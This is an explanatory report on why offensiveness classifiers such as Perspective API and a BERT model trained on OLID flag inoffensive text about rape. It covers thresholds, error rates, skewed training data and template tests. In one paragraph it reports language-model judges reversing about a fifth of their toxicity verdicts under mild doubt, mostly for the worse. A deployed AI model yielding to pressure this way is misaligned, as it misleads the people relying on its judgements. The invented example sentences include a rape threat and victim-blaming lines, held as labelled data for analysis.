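# Why offensiveness classifiers flag inoffensive talk about sexual violence and other sensitive subjects, and what follows for moderation and rewriting

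## How offensiveness classifiers work and where they are used

An offensiveness classifier is a program that gives a text a score or label for being offensive. *APPDIA* (Atwell, Hassan and Alikhani, 2022), a study of software that rewrites offensive comments, reports that one such classifier tagged the sentence "a rape victim should not be the one to blame" as offensive. The study defines offensive text as insults, profane words, hate speech or threats of violence. The sentence contains none of these and defends rape victims against a common accusation, but it does contain the word "rape", which also appears in threats and insults.

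A false positive is an inoffensive text that a classifier flags as offensive. This report covers false positives on sensitive subjects, which are topics such as rape, abuse or suicide that can distress readers however people discuss them. People write threats and jeers about rape, but they also write news reports, advice and accounts of what happened to them, and a good classifier must not flag the second group.

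Writing in July 2026, the digital-rights group EFF traced automated moderation back to spam filters and keyword blacklists, which had a fairly narrow scope for a long time. In 2017 Facebook described using AI to find and remove violent extremist posts. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told two US Senate committees that, of the ISIS and Al Qaida content Facebook removed, AI had flagged 99 percent before any person saw it. Platforms relied on automation even more in 2020, when the pandemic cut their human moderation workforce, and EFF now regards automated moderation as the norm.

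### From a text to a score, and from a score to a decision

Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe one widely used classifier in enough detail to follow a comment through it. The model reads the comment as a string of bytes, roughly one per letter in English, and looks up a list of numbers for each byte. It groups neighbouring bytes into blocks of one to four and weights the block sizes at each position, which gives it something like word fragments without a fixed vocabulary. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, then adjusts the numbers for each fragment in the light of the fragments around it. Out of this comes a single list of numbers, h, that stands for the whole comment. The last step multiplies h by a list of learned weights, w, and squeezes the result into the range between 0 and 1:

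s = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

Training sets w and all the other numbers in the model. People label comments, the model gives each comment a score s, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers little by little to reduce a penalty, −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)], where y is 1 for a comment that people labelled toxic and 0 for one that they did not. For a comment labelled harmless, the penalty is 2.3 if the score is 0.9 and only 0.1 if the score is 0.1. Any pattern in the wording that helps to predict the labels lowers the penalty, even if it has nothing to do with why people chose them. Lees and colleagues trained their model on 38 million records. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective, took the comments from Perspective's traffic, had them translated into several languages and had human annotators label them.

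Sources disagree about what a Perspective score means. Jigsaw's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, describes it as the probability that a reader would perceive the comment as having the attribute in question. Discourse, a company that makes forum software, treats it as a measure of severity, telling administrators that a score of 1 means extremely toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, accept neither interpretation, because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of comments that was half toxic, a mix no real comment section has. By their account, a score of 0.8 does not mean that eight in ten readers would object, or that the comment is twice as bad as one scoring 0.4.

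Someone still has to choose a threshold, the score above which a site treats a text as offensive. Suppose the sentence about rape victims scored 0.78. A site with a threshold of 0.7 would flag it, while a site using the same classifier with a threshold of 0.9 would not. Researchers often use 0.7, and Hartmann and colleagues call such choices ad hoc and note that many papers never report them. The direction of the setting can also confuse people. In a Discourse support thread, an administrator asked whether a higher threshold was stricter, and another user explained that it is more lenient.

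### Counting the errors

To find out how often a classifier is wrong, researchers run it on texts that people have already labelled and count the four possible outcomes. *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID), which contains 14,100 English tweets, and tested three models on 860 of them that were held out from training. The counts in the table below are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's rounded rates for the best model.

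| | Classifier flags it | Classifier lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People labelled it offensive | 151 | 89 | 240 |
| People labelled it not offensive | 43 | 577 | 620 |
| Total | 194 | 666 | 860 |

The 43 tweets in the lower left cell are the false positives. Three rates follow from the table:

- The false positive rate is the share of inoffensive texts that the classifier flags: 43 out of 620, or 6.9 percent.
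- Recall is the share of offensive texts that it flags: 151 out of 240, or 63 percent.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that are in fact offensive: 151 out of 194, or 78 percent.

Raising a classifier's threshold moves texts from the left column to the right in both rows. This lowers the false positive rate, but it also lowers recall, because some insults and threats that were flagged now pass.

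Precision also depends on how common offensive text is. Most tweets are inoffensive, so Zampieri and colleagues chose search terms to keep offensive tweets at around 30 percent of their collection. If the same classifier kept its recall and false positive rate on a forum where 1 post in 100 is offensive, then out of 10,000 posts it would flag 63 of the 100 offensive ones and about 687 of the 9,900 others. Its precision would fall from 78 percent to about 8 percent.

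The false positive rate can mislead in another way that matters more for sensitive subjects, because it averages over all inoffensive texts in the test. If ten of the 620 inoffensive tweets had discussed rape and the classifier had flagged all ten, they would be among the 43 false positives and the overall rate would still be 6.9 percent. Only a separate count for texts about rape would reveal the problem.

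### Four kinds of classifier

The simplest classifier checks each post against a list of forbidden words and flags any match. It needs no training and usually gives no score, so a site adjusts it by adding or removing words. If "rape" is on the list, it flags every sentence that contains the word, including the sentence about rape victims. Removing the word lets a rape threat through unless the threat contains another forbidden word.

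To build a fine-tuned classifier, developers take a language model already trained on a large body of general text and train it further on a smaller set of labelled comments. The classifier that tagged the sentence about rape victims was built this way. Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, with three passes over OLID's 13,240 training tweets. It reached an F1 of 80.2 out of 100 on the test tweets. F1 combines precision and recall into one figure (twice their product, divided by their sum), but it does not show what kind of inoffensive text the model gets wrong.

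Crowdworkers labelled the tweets in OLID. Zampieri and colleagues gathered the tweets by searching for phrases and political keywords, such as "she is", "gun control" and "MAGA", and asked the workers to mark a tweet as offensive if it contained profanity or a targeted offence, open or veiled. Two workers labelled each tweet. They disagreed on some part of the label in about 40 percent of cases, which a third worker's vote settled. The sentence about rape victims is also inoffensive under these instructions, so the written definition doesn't explain why it was flagged.

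A website can avoid training its own classifier by sending each comment to a scoring service, which returns a number. Perspective API has been the best known of these services since Jigsaw launched it in 2017, partly because it was free. Its main score is for toxicity. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a comment as toxic if it is rude, unreasonable or lacking in respect and would probably drive somebody out of the conversation. Perspective also gives separate scores for severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit language, and it covers 18 languages. It scores each text without information about who wrote it, to whom, or what came before. Hartmann and colleagues report that it processes only the first 501 characters.

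At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers such as the *New York Times* and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. Hartmann and colleagues sorted 223 research papers by their use of Perspective: 83 tested the classifier itself, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 61 used it to evaluate language models, and 29 used it to remove toxic text from language models' training data.

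Perspective closes on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to changes in AI capabilities and falling demand for a standalone tool. Jigsaw offers no direct help with migration and names no successor, but several alternatives exist. Detoxify is a set of free models that a site can run itself. Its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it carries over Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI has a free moderation service with thirteen fixed categories. Discourse has been directing its Perspective customers to language models.

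Discourse had already tried Detoxify, which a staff member said worked well for brands' zero-tolerance forums but flagged too much in more relaxed communities. The company therefore planned to let each forum describe in words what it allows. The newest kind of classifier uses the same idea. A large language model receives a written policy along with the post and returns a label. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two models with downloadable weights, work this way, and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two more, which reason through a developer's policy before classifying a text.

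Discourse's *Toxiciteitsdetectie instellen in uw community*, a guide to setting up toxicity detection, includes a complete policy of this kind. It lists ten grounds for calling a post "toxic", such as personal attacks and sexually explicit content, ten signs of a "positive" post, such as emotional support, and ten kinds of difficult case. The model must answer with only one of those two words. If unsure, it must answer "positive", which has roughly the same effect as a high threshold. The instruction for sensitive topics is to "monitor closely and ensure respectful engagement", which is little help in classifying a sentence that defends rape victims. An administrator can rewrite that line in a minute, whereas changing what BERT learned from OLID requires new data and retraining. This flexibility also means, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, that whoever writes the prompt now defines toxicity.

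### Where classifiers act in moderation and in rewriting

A moderation pipeline is the series of steps between a person writing a post and a site deciding what to do with it. A classifier can act before the post appears. Discourse's Perspective plugin scores the draft and, if the score is above a suggested threshold of about 0.85, prompts the writer to confirm that they want to post it. After the writer submits the post, a classifier scores it for the moderators, and the plugin flags it if the score is above about 0.9. Administrators can extend these checks to private messages, and the text of a flagged message then goes to the moderators.

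Sites handle flagged posts differently. In Discourse's language-model version, an administrator chooses what the software does before a moderator looks at the post. It can queue the post for human review, queue and hide it, or delete it and silence its author. Other sites cover a flagged post with a warning screen or show it to fewer people. Jigsaw also recommends using its scores in filters that let readers screen out toxic comments. Moderators can overturn a flag that reaches their queue, but they never learn about writers who saw a warning and gave up on posting.

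A rewriting pipeline turns offensive text into inoffensive text while trying to keep its meaning, a task also called detoxification or style transfer. First, a classifier picks out the offensive comments from among ordinary ones. People rewrite a sample of these by hand, and a language model learns from the pairs and rewrites new comments. A classifier then labels the rewrites, and the share labeled inoffensive, which Atwell and colleagues call the SafeScore, is used as a measure of success. In their study, the same BERT model picked the comments and labeled the rewrites.

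## Offensive language and sensitive subjects are different things

Whether a text is offensive depends on what its writer does with it, such as insulting or threatening someone, while whether its subject is sensitive depends only on what the text is about. A rape threat is offensive and concerns a sensitive subject. The sentence defending rape victims concerns the same subject but is not offensive, and an insult to a football referee is offensive but does not concern a sensitive subject. The definitions that developers give annotators mostly reflect this difference, but they leave gaps that matter to people who write about sexual violence.

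### What the definitions cover

OLID's definition of offensive language covers targeted offences and also profanity aimed at nobody. Zampieri and colleagues give the example of a tweet whose writer swears about the worst experience of their life. Tweets with untargeted profanity make up 551 of the 4,640 offensive tweets in OLID, or about 12 percent. By this definition, a survivor who swears while describing an assault has written an offensive post, even though it attacks nobody. A classifier that flagged the post would be correct under the definition, so a more accurate classifier would not remove the problem.

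Under Perspective's published definition, a toxic comment must be rude or something similar, and also likely to make someone leave the discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the people who labelled its training comments could call a comment toxic for either reason alone. The classifier learns from those labels rather than from the published definition. A woman's detailed account of her own rape isn't rude, so it isn't toxic by the published definition. But an annotator might reasonably expect some readers to leave the thread, and the instructions would then permit a toxic label.

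Perspective scores threats and sexually explicit language separately, which could help a site tell such an account from a rape threat. But Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw defines each attribute in a single sentence and doesn't explain how the attributes differ or how they relate to toxicity.

People confuse offensive text with text that is sexually explicit, graphic or distressing. Sexually explicit text refers to body parts or sexual acts. Graphic text gives physical detail, for example of an injury. Distressing text upsets a reader, which depends partly on who the reader is. A leaflet about contraception can be sexually explicit and an obituary can be distressing, but neither attacks anyone.

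Companies that sell moderation tools draw these lines in different places. In the *Context analysis glossary* from Unity, which makes a video-game engine, the "sexually explicit" label covers sexual language unsuitable for young audiences. It excludes sexual harassment and sexual violence, which Unity treats as more severe. Hive's *Text Moderation*, a guide to a commercial classifier's labels, has a class for phrases that explicitly "describe, condone, promote, or threaten" non-consensual or unlawful sexual activity, such as rape, so a survivor's account and a rape threat both belong in that class.

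### Eight test sentences

The table below applies four of these definitions to eight short texts. The sentence supporting a victim comes from Atwell and colleagues, and the other seven are invented. The verdicts come from reading the definitions, not from running a classifier.

| Kind of text | Sentence | Offensive under OLID's rule? | Toxic by Perspective's published definition? | Toxic under Perspective's annotator instructions? | In Hive's class? |
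|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for a victim | A rape victim should not be the one to blame. | No | No | No | No |
| News report | Police have charged a man with raping two students. | No | No | Unlikely | Yes |
| Survivor's disclosure | He held me down and raped me, and I bled for two days. | No | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Legal definition | Rape is sexual penetration without consent. | No | No | No | Yes |
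| Quoted threat | He texted me, "I'll rape you if you leave." | Unclear | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Threat | I'll rape you if you leave. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Joke | That exam raped me, lol. | Unclear | Probably | Yes | No |
| Victim-blaming | She went to his room at midnight. What did she expect? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All eight texts concern rape, but the definitions agree only on the supportive sentence and the threat. OLID's rule is hard to apply to the quoted threat because the writer is reporting the threat, not making it. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (2025) notes that platforms' policies often consider the author's intention, but OLID's rule doesn't mention intention. The joke has no swear word or target, so it might pass as inoffensive under OLID's rule, although it makes light of rape and could well drive a survivor out of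 a discussion.

The victim-blaming comment contains no harsh words. It is offensive under OLID's rule, which covers veiled offences, and disrespectful enough to be toxic under Perspective's. It falls outside Hive's class for sexual content because it names no sexual act. That isn't an error given the class's purpose, but a site that removed everything in the class would delete the news report and keep the comment.

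The comment is also easy to miss because it doesn't mention rape. Its meaning is plain under the news report, but Perspective scores a comment without the thread around it. People need context too. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* found that annotators judged a higher proportion of samples toxic when they had contextual information.

For *Distributional Semantics Approach to Detect Intent in Twitter Conversations on Sexual Assaults*, Pandey, Purohit and colleagues (2018) collected 5.4 million tweets that contained "rape" or "sexual assault", and kept the 112,369 that also contained a word such as "lie", "hoax" or "fake". Annotators sorted a sample by intent. Of the 1,163 tweets with a usable label, 46 percent were "accusational", meaning they cast doubt on accusers, showed more concern for the accused, or spread the idea that women lie about rape.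 Another 30 percent used the subject for politics or provocation, and 14 percent supported accusers or objected to injustice. Selecting tweets with words about lying inflates the accusational share, so that share doesn't describe Twitter as a whole.

One tweet labeled accusational alleges that white women have lied for generations about rape by black men. In another, labeled supportive, the writer is disgusted by a politician's claim that women on Nauru often lie about rape. Both tweets use forms of the words "rape" and "lie", and neither contains a swear word or a threat. Even the human label on the first tweet is debatable, since the tweet could be about the history of false accusations against black men.

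Pandey and colleagues also describe a psychological scale that sorts rape myths into four groups, including "she asked for it". A reader who knows that myth recognises it in the comment about the midnight visit. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate speech, which readers also need background knowledge to understand. Tan, Lyu and colleagues (2025) note in *SafeSpeech* that controlling language in abusive relationships is similarly hard to recognise, because single messages can look harmless and the abuse shows only as a pattern over a conversation.

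### Designs that separate the subject from the offence

Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021), in *Ruddit*, scored 6,000 Reddit comments on a scale from −1 (most supportive) to 1 (most offensive). Annotators saw four comments at a time and chose the most and least offensive. Each comment appeared in eight groups, and six people judged each group, which gives 48 judgements per comment. A comment's score is the share of those judgements that picked it as most offensive minus the share that picked it as least offensive. For example, a comment chosen 30 times as most offensive and 6 times as least offensive scores (30 − 6) / 48 = 0.5.

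To check whether the scores were stable, the researchers randomly split the annotations in half, calculated scores from each half and compared them. Over 100 splits, the average correlation was 0.88, where 1 means perfect agreement.

A scale with a supportive end suits sensitive subjects because a comment that defends a rape victim can score well below zero, rather than just counting as not offensive. But the instructions to annotators listed "showing anger and hostility" among the signs of offensiveness, with no exception for anger at a rapist. And when Hada and colleagues divided the scale into five bands, "raped" was among the words most strongly tied to the second most offensive band (0.2 to 0.6), along with "muslim" and "gay". Many of the comments in that band containing "raped" may have been attacks or jokes, but a classifier trained on these scores would still associate the word with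 the offensive end of the scale.

The Ruddit results also suggest how much classifiers depend on explicit language. With all comments included, the best model's predictions correlated at 0.89 with the annotators' scores. When the researchers removed every comment with a swear word and trained and tested again, the correlation fell to 0.81. Part of that drop may come from the narrower range of scores among the remaining comments. The model still predicted most of the ranking without swear words, so such models can detect veiled offence, though less accurately.

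Another design uses one classifier for the subject and a second for offensiveness. *No Offense Taken* (Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku, 2023) used both to label the replies of BlenderBot, a chatbot, to questions written by a language model. When the language model wrote questions from a simple prompt, 34.5 percent of replies touched on a sensitive topic but only 1.67 percent were offensive. Even if every offensive reply was on a sensitive topic, about 95 percent of the replies on sensitive topics were inoffensive.

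The researchers then trained the question-writer to provoke offensive replies. In the most extreme case, the share of replies labelled sensitive rose to 81 percent and the share labelled offensive to 69 percent. By then 83 percent of the questions contained the same word for a body part, so most of the conversation was sexually explicit. The overlap between the two labels therefore depends heavily on the texts. Srivastava and colleagues counted five topics as sensitive: drugs, politics, religion, medical advice, and a combined category for relationships, dating and material unsuitable for work. Sexual violence had no category of its own, and the percentages come from classifiers' labels of a chatbot's replies, so they don't measure how well this design would handle survivors' posts.

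*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy for training language models that covers sexual violence much more specifically. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a document setting out the values they wanted a model to have. A language model used it to write short ethical reflections, which the researchers inserted into about a tenth of their training documents. Under the constitution, text is in violation if it shifts responsibility from perpetrators to victims, whether by pointing to clothing, behaviour, intoxication or a relationship, or if it claims that victims exaggerate, invite or secretly desire sexual violence. Critical, documentary and survivor-centred accounts are welcome, and journalism and fiction about sexual violence are not automatically violations. The test is whether the text is critical, empathetic or documentary, or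 whether it eroticises, glamorises or normalises the harm.

The annotating model's instructions separate a text's subject from the writer's stance. The model first identifies themes such as sexual violence, then assesses whether the text endorses, normalises or teaches harm, or only depicts, discusses or reports it. It must cite the relevant section in either case, so a citation identifies the subject and doesn't imply a violation. All eight test sentences would get a citation for sexual violence, but only the threat, the victim-blaming and probably the joke would count as violations. Minder and colleagues' main results concern how the trained models behave, not how often the annotating model mislabels a survivor's account as an endorsement.

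### The argument that some of these flags are correct

Someone could still defend a flag on the survivor's disclosure, by reasoning as follows:

1. A detailed account of rape distresses some readers, and some of them leave the discussion.
2. The purpose of a classifier is to predict reactions like these.
3. People disagree about what is offensive, so there is no correct verdict apart from how readers react.
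4. A flag on the account is therefore correct if enough readers would react badly to it.

The claim about distress is plausible, and experience does affect how people judge comments. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people and found that those who had personally been harassed were more likely to flag a random comment from Reddit, Twitter or 4chan as toxic. This doesn't mean they would flag a survivor's account. They may be quicker to notice veiled victim-blaming, which is a reason to flag the comment about the midnight visit but not the disclosure.

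The premise about the purpose of classifiers is true of only some of them. OLID's rule doesn't refer to readers' reactions, so the argument doesn't justify the flag on the sentence about rape victims, which came from a classifier trained on OLID. Perspective fits the premise better, at least under its looser annotator instructions. But Hartmann and colleagues doubt that toxic comments reliably drive people away. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, and they argue that the same content can repel some readers and engage others. Distress also doesn't always make people leave, since a reader can find a survivor's account painful and stay to offer support.

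Annotators disagree, but some of the figures exaggerate how much. The 40 percent disagreement among OLID's crowdworkers includes disputes about the type and target of an offence. When five experts labelled 21 trial tweets simply as offensive or not, their agreement was 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Tweets about sexual assault seem harder to label. Pandey and colleagues could use fewer than half of their 2,500 tweets because the labels on the rest fell below their confidence cut-off. However, their task had four labels for intent, which is more demanding than a yes or no on offensiveness. In the study of contextual understanding, the balance of toxic and non-toxic judgements also varied with annotators' gender, age and political orientation.

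Asking a language model doesn't settle such disputes. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports tests of nine models on examples the researchers chose because models were likely to be uncertain about them. When follow-up messages expressed mild doubt, the models changed an average of 19 percent of their yes-or-no verdicts on toxic and benign statements about demographic groups. Across the datasets with known answers, changes under pressure were far more often for the worse than for the better.

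Disagreement about what is offensive is a reason to be cautious about borderline texts such as the exam joke, and it supports leaving a disputed text alone as much as it supports flagging it. Hada and colleagues say their scores represent what most of their annotators thought and are not the only appropriate values. But disagreement can't justify the flag on the sentence about rape victims unless some readers find that sentence offensive, and these studies offer no evidence that any do.

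The argument still supports warning readers. A warning describes what they are about to read, so likely distress is a good reason for one, and sites such as Meta's already use warning screens. But calling a text offensive is a judgement about what the writer has done, which readers' distress can't establish. Even a warning would suit the survivor's disclosure, with its physical detail, much better than the legal definition. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers, cautions that a reply refusing a harmful request can itself be flagged if it discusses harmful content, and advises against using scores to block text automatically. A site needs separate labels to put a warning on the disclosure and remove the rape threat, because no threshold can separate them if both score 0.8 for toxicity.

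## How training data ties words such as "rape" to the offensive label

The most likely reason the classifier flags "a rape victim should not be the one to blame" is its training data. If most of the training comments that contain "rape" are threats, insults and jeers, the word is good evidence of offence in that data, and the classifier treats it as evidence of offence in other text too. This is a word association, a link the classifier learns between a word and the offensive label from patterns in the training data rather than from the meaning of the text.

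### How developers gather the examples

Offensive posts are too rare to collect at random. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 3 percent of tweets are abusive. At 1 percent, annotators would have to read 100,000 tweets to find 1,000 abusive ones. Developers therefore look where abuse is common. For Jigsaw's competition data, the organisers took a random sample of Wikipedia comments and added more from users blocked after reports of personal attacks.

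For OLID, Zampieri and colleagues tried nine search terms and dropped three that returned little offensive language, including "medical marijuana", which returned none. They kept "gun control", where 35 percent of tweets were offensive, and a filter for tweets that Twitter itself had marked as unsafe, where 59 percent were. None of the terms concerns sexual violence. A tweet containing "rape" entered OLID only if it also matched a term such as "she is" or "antifa", and half of the collection came from political searches. Those searches probably returned more quarrels than court reports or survivors' accounts.

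Ordinary use of the word is more varied. Demos, a British think tank, collected over 100,000 tweets containing "rape" in the winter of 2013–14 and judged that more than one in ten were threatening. In *This Is Your Brain Online*, Carl Miller describes a smaller sample that he and his Demos colleagues drew from 30,000 such tweets sent on a single day. About 40 percent were serious discussions of news stories, the treatment of victims or ways to combat rape. Just under 30 percent used the word casually, as a metaphor or joke, and 12 percent were threats, insults or very sexist remarks. Most of the rest made no sense out of context. The sample was small, and Twitter has changed a great deal since then, but fewer than half of the sampled tweets were offensive even if every casual use is counted as offensive.

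### A worked example

Suppose a developer collects 10,000 comments, of which 1,000 are offensive, and "rape" occurs in 60 of them. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Offensive | Inoffensive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "rape" | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Does not contain "rape" | 952 | 8,988 | 9,940 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Only 10 percent of all the comments are offensive, but 80 percent of those containing "rape" are. A simple Bayesian classifier uses this difference directly. It starts from the overall odds of offence, here 1 to 9, and multiplies them by a factor for each word in the comment. The factor is the word's frequency in offensive comments divided by its frequency in inoffensive ones. "Rape" occurs in 4.8 percent of the offensive comments and 0.133 percent of the inoffensive ones, so its factor is 36:

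odds = (1/9) × 36 = 4

Odds of 4 to 1 mean an 80 percent probability that the comment is offensive. To bring that below 50 percent, the comment's other words must together be more than four times as common in inoffensive comments as in offensive ones. On a site with a threshold of 70 percent, a factor of about 1.7 is enough.

Most of the other words in the sentence about rape victims, such as "a", "be" and "the", are about equally common in both kinds of comment, so their factors are close to 1. The result therefore depends mainly on "victim" and "blame". Both occur in sympathetic comments, but people also write "stop playing the victim" and "you only have yourself to blame". If each word is twice as common in inoffensive comments, the probability falls to 50 percent. If each is equally common in both, it stays at 80 percent, and if each is one and a half times as common in offensive comments,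 it rises to 90 percent.

The word "not" doesn't help either, because this classifier ignores word order. It gives the same score to "Should a rape victim not be the one to blame?", which uses the same words to suggest that victims are at fault.

### Why reading the whole sentence helps only partly

A transformer such as BERT uses neighbouring words, so it can distinguish "rape victim" from "rape you". The general text used in its first training also included neutral uses of "rape". But fine-tuning strengthens a distinction only as far as doing so lowers the penalty for wrong scores, and in the worked example this distinction lowers it very little. Under the penalty described earlier, giving all 60 comments a score of 0.8 produces a total penalty of 30. Giving all 10,000 comments a score of 0.1, regardless of their words, produces a total of about 3,250. Perfectly separating the 12 harmless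 comments from the 48 offensive ones would remove less than 1 percent of that larger total. Recognising common insults would lower the penalty far more.

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) make the same point about their own models at Jigsaw in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. The models could use context, but training included too few examples to require it, so they overgeneralised from single words.

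The BERT classifier's flag on the sentence about rape victims fits this account but doesn't prove it. Atwell and colleagues present the sentence as an example of trouble with sensitive subjects and don't trace the flag to a particular word. A simple check would be to replace "rape" with "robbery" and score the sentence again.

Word associations also appear in reward models, which developers use to steer language models towards answers people prefer. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In one model, "rape" scored near the very bottom, which is reasonable for that question, but so did "blacks" and "pathologist". In another, "homosexuals" ranked second to last. Christian and colleagues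 suspect that identity groups appear disproportionately often in the answers marked as rejected in training. Negative words tended to score higher when the question asked for the worst thing ever, so the scores also depend on context. These models score answers to questions, so the results can't show how often an offensiveness classifier flags a survivor's post.

### Imbalances in real training data

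The clearest example involves football, an inoffensive subject. Wiegand and colleagues examined a widely used set of 16,165 tweets collected by searching for topics that attract abuse. Many of the tweets discuss whether women should be football commentators, often in sexist terms. The words that best predicted abuse in this set included "commentator", "football" and "announcer", and "pedophile" ranked fifth.

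The researchers trained a classifier on the set and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70 percent of them. The researchers read the tweets and found that at most 5 percent were abusive, so at least 65 in every 100 tweets were false positives. The usual testing, in which they trained and tested the classifier on different parts of the same set, had not revealed this problem. The classifier reached an F1 of 80.5 because the test tweets had the same skew as the training tweets. F1 fell to 74.7 after they removed 25 innocent topic words, and to 61.2 when they tested the classifier on Wikipedia comments instead. Some of that last drop may come from differences between Twitter and Wikipedia.

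The 80 percent in the worked example is also realistic for some words. In another dataset that Wiegand and colleagues examined, the word "Jew" occurred 256 times, and almost 80 percent of those mentions were in abusive posts.

There is less evidence for "rape" itself. A search found no count of "rape" or "abuse" by label in OLID, in Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments or in Civil Comments, a large collection of comments from news sites. This is surprising, because the datasets are public and the count would take a few lines of code. The most direct evidence is the link between "raped" and higher offensiveness scores in Ruddit.

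*On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020) used software to group Wikipedia comments by the words that tend to occur together. One group, whose typical words include "kill", "die", "jewish" and "islam", has 997 comments, and about 34 percent of them are toxic (the paper prints the fraction 0.34 with a percent sign). In a much larger group about editors and administrators, 13 percent are toxic. Comments about violence and religion are therefore more likely to be labelled toxic in this data, though the share is well short of 80 percent. The group mixes several subjects, and its typical words don't include any for sexual violence.

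In *Hidden behind the obvious*, Yin and Zubiaga (2022) counted slurs and swear words in a version of OLID that other researchers had relabelled. Of the 2,054 tweets with such a word, 72 percent were labelled offensive or abusive, compared with 26 percent of the tweets without one. Under OLID's rule, a swear word can itself make a tweet offensive, so part of that difference reflects the definition rather than a mistaken association. No such rule applies to "rape", so any imbalance for that word would come from which tweets were chosen and how annotators judged them.

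### Adding inoffensive examples

Dixon and colleagues were the first at Jigsaw to measure such an imbalance and try to correct it. Early versions of their toxicity classifier gave high scores to sentences like "I am a gay man". They had trained it on 127,820 Wikipedia comments, in which "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of comments overall. If about 9.6 percent of the training comments were toxic, as in their test data, then about 58 percent of those containing "gay" were toxic. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) reports a direct count from the published data, in which 57.4 percent of 868 comments containing "gay" were toxic. Other identity terms were less skewed, with "Muslim" twice as common in toxic comments as in comments overall and "feminist" equally common in both.

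To correct the imbalance, Dixon and colleagues added harmless text containing the worst-affected terms until each term's toxic share matched that of the whole dataset. They did this separately for comments of different lengths, since toxic comments tend to be short. The new text came from Wikipedia articles, so it needed almost no labelling. The researchers checked 1,000 of the passages and found 99.5 percent harmless. They added 4,620 passages in all, and trained a control model with 4,620 randomly chosen passages to test whether more data of any kind would help.

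They tested the models on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting 51 identity terms into templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___". They measured the gap between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate, then added up the gaps. The total was 29 percent lower for the corrected model than for the original, and 5 percent higher for the control. The corrected model did almost as well as the original on ordinary Wikipedia comments. It had a 95.9 percent chance of scoring a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, compared with 96.0 percent for the original.

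In the worked example, the same remedy would require about 440 more inoffensive comments containing "rape", on top of the original 12. Wikipedia articles could supply that many passages, but their style is much closer to a legal definition than to a survivor's account of an assault. A model trained on them might learn that "rape" is harmless in encyclopaedic prose and still flag the survivor's account. Dixon and colleagues chose their 51 terms by hand, and all of them describe people's identities, so the study offers no evidence about words for sexual violence.

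### Testing Perspective one word at a time

Jigsaw updated Perspective to reduce these associations. In *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) then tested Perspective with a much longer list of words. They wanted to know whether political scientists could use it to measure civility in news programmes. Raters scored 219 passages from three American programmes on a scale from 1 (most civil) to 10 (least civil). They gave *PBS NewsHour* an average of 3.9 and MSNBC's *The Rachel Maddow Show* 5.0, but Perspective gave PBS the higher toxicity score, 0.17 against 0.15. Perspective missed much of the sarcasm on MSNBC, and the researchers suspected that it was also reacting to ordinary words in the news.

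To find those words, they took 2,671 words from the programmes and set aside 65 that they considered offensive. They inserted each word into five sentences:

- We wrote ___ on the page.
- They whispered ___ to themselves.
- I erased the word ___ from the page.
- You didn't write ___.
- Did he say ___?

None of these sentences is offensive, whichever word fills the gap. The 2,606 inoffensive words scored 0.11 on average and the offensive ones 0.48.

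Words for sexual violence were among the inoffensive words that caused errors. "Rape", "raped", "rapist", "sexually" and "sodomized" all scored 0.5 or more in at least one sentence, as did "killed", "women", "gay" and "Muslim". Hede and colleagues also list 325 words that stayed below 0.5 in every sentence but had a higher average score than common words from the news. These include "abuse", "assaulted", "molested", "she", "her" and "child". Words needed an average of only about 0.11 to make this second list, so some may have raised scores only slightly. "Victim" and "blame" are on neither list, but the researchers don't say whether they tested them.

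Perspective did more than detect particular words, since nearly half of the offensive words scored below 0.5 in all five sentences. But the errors still included "gay" and "Muslim", so the correction had not fully worked. Jigsaw had checked the correction with sentences such as "I am gay", and the association reappeared in sentences of a different form.

Template tests are useful because only one word changes, so any difference between the scores for "rape" and "table" in the same sentence must come from that word. But they are a poor guide to how often a classifier makes mistakes on real text, because a sentence of five or six words gives it little other context and few people write "They whispered rape to themselves." The word list also depends on how many templates the researchers tried. A word made the first list if its score reached 0.5 in any one template, so with ten templates instead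 of five the list could only have stayed the same or grown. A higher threshold, such as 0.7, would tend to shorten it.

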